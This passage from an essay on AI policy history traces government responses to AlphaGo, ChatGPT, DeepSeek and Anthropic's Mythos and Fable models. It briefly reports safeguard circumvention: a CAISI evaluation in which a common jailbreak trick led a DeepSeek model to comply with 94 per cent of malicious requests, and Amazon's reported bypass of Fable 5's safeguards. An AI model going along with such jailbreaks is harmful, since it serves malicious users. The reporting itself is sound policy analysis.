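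The Japanese project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Strategic Computing alone therefore cost more than twice as much as the project that had helped to justify it. The gap would be wider at the exchange rates of the early 1980s, when the yen was weaker.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's worst fear, that Japan would take over artificial intelligence, did not come true. Roland and Shiman conclude that the American programme, Strategic Computing, also failed to achieve the machine intelligence it had promised, although it helped to make parallel computers practical. Those who raised the alarm had overestimated the technology as well as Japan. In a Pentagon advisory study of December 1984, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, who headed the research company MITRE,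 had already doubted that AI was ready for the uses DARPA had promised. Brooks recommended that the military back small, powerful computers, which the commercial market was already improving. Roland and Shiman think he foresaw an important development that DARPA missed.

### AlphaGo and China's plan

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, by four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many specialists had expected a machine to need another decade to win.

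On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. A group of specialists on Chinese technology policy translated it into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

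In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee, who had once run Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". In his account, they set off a rush of enthusiasm for AI among Chinese investors, entrepreneurs and officials, and the government issued its AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last defeat. Lee knew the industry well, but he also ran a fund that invested in it and stood to gain from the excitement.

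The short interval is a reason to doubt that Ke Jie's defeat caused the plan. The State Council completed the document on 8 July, six weeks after the match, which is very little time to draft a national strategy and get the ministries to agree on it. Lee Sedol's defeat, sixteen months before the plan, is a more plausible trigger.

Chinese officials had begun work that led to an AI policy even before that match. The State Council's 2015 "Internet Plus" policy aimed to spread internet technology through the economy. Officials then wrote an AI plan to carry it out, dated May 2016, which CSET translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2022). Lee Sedol's defeat may have sped up the 2016 plan, but it cannot explain the 2015 policy. USITO's *State Council Releases AI Development Plan* also connects the 2017 strategy to the Made in China 2025 manufacturing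 programme and to a robotics plan for 2016 to 2020.

American policy papers probably mattered too. The Obama White House published a report on AI policy and a research strategy in October 2016. The opening section of the Chinese plan, which explains why China needs a strategy, mentions neither these papers nor AlphaGo. It refers to developed countries that were "intensifying the introduction of plans and strategies" for AI, and it presents China's plan as necessary in that competition. If we take this section at face value, the State Council was responding more to other governments than to AlphaGo. However, the omission is only weak evidence that AlphaGo mattered less, because a government may not want to credit a foreign company with changing its mind.

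China's big technology firms had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, according to Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes a boom in which seemingly every mid-sized technology company wanted to show off a self-driving car, and advertisements on the Shanghai metro offered English lessons taught by AI. AlphaGo most likely gave more urgency to work that companies and ministries had already begun, much as Sputnik sped up Pentagon reforms that Eisenhower already wanted.

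### Who gained authority in China

The Ministry of Science and Technology gained the most. It got a new office to carry out the plan and, with other departments, responsibility for the major research projects. A senior officials' committee on science and technology reform would coordinate the ministries, and a new advisory committee would study long-term questions. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wrote its own action plan for the years to 2020, which gave industry more immediate guidance and some measurable targets. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes it as one of several plans that filled in the details.

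China's central government set the goals for AI but left many decisions to local governments and companies. The State Council issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) with a notice telling every provincial government and ministry to "carefully implement" it. Local governments could run trials, and Beijing would spread the methods that worked. Companies would choose which technologies to pursue and play the main role in developing product standards. The State Council also expected the market to play the dominant role in financing AI, with public money guiding investment and supporting basic research.

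The State Council set a slower timetable for oversight. It wanted the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, and the first AI laws and the ability to assess and control security risks by 2025. Officials would eventually supervise the design and use of AI systems, while companies practised "self-discipline". The plan itself did not require companies to obtain a licence before releasing a system.

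The 2017 plan did, however, encourage the government to use AI to watch the public. The State Council asked for intelligent monitoring platforms for criminal investigation and counter-terrorism, and hoped that AI would help officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". Police and local officials could acquire new tools under the plan years before 2023, when Chinese regulators issued binding rules for companies that offer generative AI.

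## What did governments do after ChatGPT and DeepSeek?

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in conversation, on 30 November 2022. GPT-4, a much more capable model, followed on 14 March 2023. Researchers had been using OpenAI's earlier models for more than two years, so the surprise was greatest among the public and ministers, many of whom had never tried such a system. The United States could regulate OpenAI as a domestic company, while the United Kingdom, the European Union and China had to respond to a foreign one. All four already had plans for AI, and those plans explain much of what they did next.

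### Britain builds a testing institute

In July 2022 the British government proposed to regulate AI without a dedicated law. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, would apply a few common principles to AI in their own fields. Ministers kept to this plan in a white paper of March 2023. ChatGPT's main effect was to add a central body. In April 2023 ministers announced a taskforce on the most advanced models, with an initial £100 million. They soon chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead it, reporting to the prime minister and the technology secretary. They named it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park.

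The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, says one of the institute's purposes is to keep Britain and the world from being "caught off guard" by progress in AI. It also argues that only governments can test models for some national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, technology secretary Kyle (2025) said the new name better described what the staff had always done, which was to study risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks rather than bias or free speech. But he also announced that the institute would launch a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, and would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security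 Centre. The institute stayed in the technology department, so this was more a change of partners and priorities than a transfer of authority to security agencies.

By 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and employed over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26. DSIT plans to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, a cut of about 9 per cent even before inflation. The institute is still well funded by international standards. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its American counterpart's budget at $10 million a year.

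The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to access AI models. In July 2025, the government was asked whether it would grant such power. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, repeating the 2022 plan. Labour's 2024 election manifesto had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no government AI bill in September 2026. Ministers did pass narrower legislation. In an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief in May 2026, a minister cited new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

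The institute depended on the companies' consent to test their models. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it access first, although American testers had it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. It is unclear who made that decision. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testers outside the United States. That seems too strong for early September, when the institute could still test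 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that tests of the latest models had resumed, but he would not promise that the access was permanent.

By then the institute had moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Andy Burnham had abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, and AI strategy moved along with the institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A new AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser would work alongside the institute. This clearly brought the institute closer to the prime minister, but the government gave economic growth and better public services as its reasons and did not mention a dangerous model. Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random,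 according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

In a letter that September to the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He set out plans in October. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that they contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, made the same complaint about the whole system. It found that no public body had the power to demand access to a model, make a company report an incident or stop a release. Members wanted a separate regulator with those powers, so that the government's AI institute could remain a scientific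 body, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers need not accept the committee's advice. Four years after ChatGPT, the prime minister has much more control over Britain's AI policy, but companies still decide whether to release their models.

### America requires reports, then stops

American officials had also started work before ChatGPT. In a law passed at the start of 2021, Congress told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. The White House issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Companies didn't have to follow either document. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, built on both but also imposed a duty on companies.

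Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to bind private firms. The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. It defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if the company had added safeguards against such uses.

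Companies had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected those runs, who held the finished model's parameters, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Officials cannot easily tell in advance whether a model will be dangerous, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in until Commerce could write a better test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A company can estimate the number of operations before training begins, which makes the rule easy to apply. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second. Running at that theoretical maximum, a cluster would need about twelve days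 to train a model to the 10^26 limit. No publicly known model had reached that limit in October 2023, so the order was aimed at the next generation.

Biden's order required companies to report the results of relevant tests, which gave the government a power to inspect, but it gave no official the power to stop a release. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, overstates the order by describing it as requiring companies to test their models before release. The reporting system was still unfinished when Biden left office, because BIS, the export-control bureau, had proposed a permanent rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it.

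The Commerce Department created the American AI Safety Institute inside NIST that same week, separately from the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before release. Congress gave it little money. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that it received up to $10 million for 2024. A federal modernisation fund added another $10 million, but agencies must usually repay such money within five years.

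President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. His administration called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". The revocation also ended the duty to report. The institute survived because it did not depend on the order, and it became CAISI that June with its voluntary agreements intact. Egan and colleagues wanted Congress to give CAISI $59.2 million a year and 100 staff. Trump's AI plan had given it more work, but his budget request would have cut NIST's funding by almost a third. The Senate instead proposed a small increase for NIST, with $6 million for CAISI.

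The administration did try to centralise authority in one respect, by limiting state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against these laws, which he considered a costly patchwork, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them. A president cannot void a state law by order, so his officials could mainly challenge the laws in court and use federal grants to put pressure on states. The White House did not propose comparable federal duties for developers, so companies stood to gain more authority than Washington did.

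### The European Union adds a chapter to its law

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, had published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI according to its use. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have heavy duties, while one selling a spam filter would have almost none. A model like GPT-4 has no single use, so it did not fit this scheme.

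EU member states had been discussing general-purpose AI systems since late 2021. They drafted a compromise before ChatGPT's release and approved it a week after, on 6 December 2022. The compromise left most of the details to later legislation, and ChatGPT made that delay hard to defend. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for direct duties on the makers of general-purpose models. In November France, Germany and Italy resisted this, partly to protect their own young AI companies, and suggested codes of conduct instead. The negotiators agreed on binding rules in December 2023.

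The chapter they added requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models trained with fewer operations.

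The chapter moved authority from firms to government, and within government from the member states to the European Commission. National authorities oversee most uses of AI under the act, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It set up an AI Office in early 2024 to do so. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

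Of the four governments, the EU made the largest and most durable change in formal authority over frontier models, because it used a statute that included a power to stop them. This was partly luck, since a bill was already going through the legislature when ChatGPT appeared. Britain had chosen not to have a bill, so its ministers had nothing to amend.

The Commission's powers are too new to judge by results. They cover only models offered in the EU, so a company that fears a European inspection can still release its best model elsewhere first. When the Commission wanted to examine Mythos in the spring of 2026, before its enforcement powers began, Anthropic reportedly said it needed permission from the US government. The Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement on access, according to PPC Land, but the terms were not fully clear.

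### China extends its rules for the internet

China was the quickest to impose legally binding rules on companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. It issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, with six other agencies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the rules were meant for the Chinese companies that had rushed to build their own versions.

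The regulators could act so fast because they already had most of the rules they needed. They had adopted rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, they adopted rules for "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Both sets required some companies to register their algorithms with the government, and the 2023 measures extended that system to chatbots. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, it must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. It must also keep the service's output in line with "core socialist values".

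The measures became milder between April and July. The draft required companies to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, which no developer of a language model can guarantee. The final text required effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted research and any service that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a powerful model without asking for approval. Beijing wanted to control what citizens read without slowing its companies down, and the exemption allowed it to do so.

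In practice this was a licensing system. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August 2023, after the authorities had approved them. Authority moved from firms to the state, and the internet regulator became the leading agency for chatbots, although the science ministry had gained the most from the 2017 plan. The rules were a ministerial regulation, which ranks below a law passed by the legislature. ChatGPT probably sped them up by some months, but Chinese chatbots would very likely have had to register anyway, because the deep synthesis rules were issued before ChatGPT was released.

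### What Washington did about DeepSeek

On the day Trump revoked Order 14110, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. DeepSeek claimed results close to those of OpenAI's o1 and let anyone download the model for free. A week later, on 27 January 2025, the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that companies would need fewer of its chips. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

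The first official response was to keep DeepSeek off government devices. The Navy warned its personnel not to use it, NASA blocked it, and Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January. New York and Virginia did the same in February, and parts of the Commerce Department in March. Members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it from all federal devices. Late in 2025 Congress included a ban for the Defense Department in its annual defence act. All these measures concerned governments' own devices. Ordinary Americans could still use DeepSeek's app, and companies could still build products on its model. The states also made their own decisions, so this was not centralisation in any of the senses used here.

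DeepSeek did not settle the argument over US export controls on chips. Supporters of the controls, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argued that they had left DeepSeek short of chips and that Washington should tighten them. Opponents replied that Chinese engineers had responded to the shortage by learning to use chips more efficiently. The Trump administration tightened some controls and loosened others. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. In May it announced that it would rescind a broad rule on chip exports that the Biden administration had issued a week before DeepSeek released its R1 model. In July it agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, and in December Trump said he would permit sales of a much more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

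The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. DeepSeek cannot have prompted it, although the plan presents AI as a race and people often treat it as an answer to China. Trump ordered the plan on 23 January, three days after R1's release and four days before the market fell. Most of the plan concerned promoting AI, for example by removing regulations and speeding up data centre construction. It contained some preparation for oversight, including work for CAISI on national security risks, but Egan and colleagues call it "a high-level blueprint" that left questions about authority open.

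The plan also asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for bias towards the Communist Party. CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025 and judged them weaker and less secure than the best American models. When the testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the findings to urge people to rely on American AI. The tests may well have been sound, but CAISI is supposed to promote American technology as well as measure it, and it did both in the same document. The evaluation did not restrict anyone's use of DeepSeek.

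### Why there was no second Sputnik response

In Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, the economist Alex Tabarrok asked why America had responded so differently to "similar challenges". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the National Science Foundation's budget tripled in a year, NASA's eventually rose to nearly 5 per cent of federal spending, and the country welcomed foreign scientists. After DeepSeek, Trump proposed to cut the foundation's budget by 56 per cent and that of the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 per cent, while raising tariffs and driving foreign researchers away.

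Part of the contrast Tabarrok finds between the responses to Sputnik and DeepSeek comes from how he compares them. He sets about a decade of policy after Sputnik against the first months after DeepSeek. NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s because of Kennedy's moon programme, and Tabarrok himself doubts that the easier immigration rules were a direct response to Sputnik. He also compares money that Congress had spent with cuts that a president had only requested. But much of the contrast remains in a fairer comparison. Within ten months of Sputnik, Congress had passed laws creating NASA and reorganising the Pentagon, whereas it did nothing comparable in the ten months after DeepSeek released R1.

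The most obvious explanation for why Washington did not found a NASA for AI is that private companies were already spending the money, whereas in 1957 hardly anyone but the government would pay for a rocket. Egan and colleagues report that American private investment in AI came to $109.1 billion in 2024, almost twelve times China's, and that four companies expected to invest as much as $320 billion in 2025. The private sector also owned almost 94 per cent of the computing power in the United States. Marginal Revolution notes that the big technology firms spent more on research than the whole federal government. A crash programme would have duplicated what the companies were doing. Private spending does not explain the proposed cuts to science, which the administration wanted for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek, including its quarrel with the universities.

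Sputnik and DeepSeek also posed different threats. Sputnik raised the prospect of a Soviet missile attack, whereas DeepSeek had roughly matched a model that an American company had already released. DeepSeek also released its model for free, so many American programmers saw it as a gift. Nvidia's shareholders had the most reason to panic on 27 January. The lack of a military threat probably explains the lack of public fear, but officials do not always need public fear to act. Britain built its institute, and the EU wrote its new chapter, without a foreign military threat.

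Domestic politics probably explains more. The Democrats controlled Congress in 1957, and Johnson could use its hearings to press a Republican president. In 2025 Trump's own party controlled both houses, so nobody with Johnson's power over hearings had a reason to turn DeepSeek into a scandal. The presidents' existing plans also differed. Eisenhower already wanted more central control of military research when Sputnik went up, while Trump had come to office promising to remove rules on AI and could present DeepSeek as one more reason to do so.

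## What did governments do after Claude Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public (InfoQ, 2026). The company described the model as excellent at finding security flaws in software, a skill that helps both attackers and defenders. According to the Miami Herald, it first limited Mythos to certain companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, for defensive work in a programme called Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Glasswing grew in early June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries.

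The Trump administration had spent its first year removing rules on AI. In 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The administration was also on bad terms with Anthropic. In March 2026 the company tried to limit military use of its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the White House responded by banning Claude from all military use, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. This dispute makes it harder to tell how much officials were later reacting to the model and how much to the company.

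### Testing agreements and a cancelled ceremony

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. It had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations. The new agreements were voluntary, like the old ones, so this first step extended an arrangement that Biden's officials had started.

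The day before, news outlets had reported that the administration was considering a stronger measure, an executive order on cybersecurity and "pre-clearance" of new models. Pre-clearance would require a company to get the government's permission before releasing a model.

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. One official said Sacks had made the call "unbeknownst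 to anybody".

The details of the call come from unnamed officials, but they fit what Trump told reporters. He said he postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. If the officials are right, a man who no longer held the adviser's post stopped an order that several departments had prepared.

Trump's supporters disagreed about how far the order should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the administration officials who took the risks seriously and wanted it signed. A few days before the signing ceremony, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies asked for mandatory testing of advanced models, which went well beyond the draft.

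### What Order 14409 says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences from the leaked May draft. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release to other partners, down from up to 90 in the draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the drafters of the review system must consult.

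Much of the White House order concerns the government's own defences. CISA had 30 days to issue binding security directives to civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

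Section 3, which deals with frontier models, required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a four-step review system within 60 days, by 1 August.

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
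3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

In the third step, the order counts the 30 days of access back from release to trusted partners, which normally comes before general release. A participating company could therefore wait more than a month before selling the model to the public. Breaking Defense (2026) instead describes this step as 30 days of access before publication.

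The NSA director sets the threshold. He must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but he does not need their agreement. The Secretary of Commerce and NIST have a say in the design of the overall review system, but the order does not require the NSA director to consult them about the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI, which had more experience testing models before release than any other civilian office in the government.

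Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The review is therefore voluntary, and a company can keep its model out without breaking the order. The order also gives no official the power to stop a release if the tests go badly.

Section 3(c), however, only prevents officials from using this section of the order as the basis for a licensing scheme. It does not forbid them to use another law. Section 5 preserves departments' existing statutory authority and adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company could not rely on section 3(c) to defeat a licensing requirement. The Commerce Department imposed such a requirement on Anthropic ten days later.

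### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal cited unnamed sources. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a second-hand account, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

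Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. Budd knew of the instruction from the Journal, so his letter does not independently confirm it.

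ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, CAISI, had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and had staff reporting to the White House. CAISI had published an evaluation of a new DeepSeek model as recently as 1 May, so the change came quickly.

The centre, by now renamed CAISSI, continued some public work. In October it issued voluntary guidance with the NSA and CISA on incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The same month it helped Scale AI produce a 600-question test of how much help AI models give with chemistry that could serve good or harmful ends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale itself ran the test on about 30 frontier models and described the results. The public could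 still read the government's advice and learn about some of its methods, but could no longer read its findings about particular models.

This moved authority from a civilian unit to a security agency, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June also expanded the security agencies' role. It told them to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, and it directed the NSA and several other bodies to help companies protect their data centres and AI technology. However, CAISI kept its testing agreements and technical staff, and officials still relied on its tests, as Anthropic's talks with the government later that month showed.

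### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June, the day the Journal's report appeared. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people abroad, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The requirement could apply inside the country because American export law already treats transferring controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export.

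The letter still allowed Anthropic to serve American citizens, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This made a complete shutdown almost unavoidable, although the government had not ordered one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was shutting off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

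The government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to send such a letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two legal grounds. A 2018 statute lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

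Mayer Brown considered several parts of the argument new. Earlier American controls on AI covered a model's weights (its parameters), because someone who copies them can run the model anywhere. A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives the weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS could not yet do so. The firm also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners. It accepted that reports of the models' offensive skills gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

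One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls before the end of the month, so the court may have nothing left to decide. If so, the department could claim the same authority over another company without any court having ruled on whether it is lawful.

### How the controls came off

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle quickly. It had recently filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation above $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. Officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns.

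Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the weaker and more heavily guarded version, remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as reserving Lutnick's right to change the list "at any time", so for a few days a cabinet secretary personally decided which organisations could use a commercial product.

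The second letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its statement that a licence was "no longer required" for their export or transfer. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, which the company trained with the government's help. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

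The company also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to models that are a significant advance in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's own technical staff on hand during the tests;
- quick reports of serious misuse and of ways around the safeguards, and a first look at its threat intelligence before publication;
- research teams and computing power for joint work on AI security;
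- cooperation on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic presented these commitments partly as a continuation of nearly two years of work with the government. But when Lutnick explained in his letter of 26 June why he was relaxing the controls, he mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", so the commitments were probably a condition for relaxing them. They also go further than Order 14409, under which the government asks developers for access to a model but not for staff or computing power. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He could have meant only the new safeguards, but the phrase could cover almost anything a government might want from a model.

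Mythos 5's earlier users did not all regain access immediately after the second letter. On 30 June Anthropic said it had restored access for a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on the other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. It was consulting officials even though, as far as the letter stated the law, it no longer needed a licence to serve those partners and could make the decision itself.

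OpenAI received no such letter, but on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. DW reports that the government had asked for this limit. OpenAI accepted it as a short-term step but said that such government reviews were not sustainable. Washington had just forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two products, so the company had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

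### Europe and Britain

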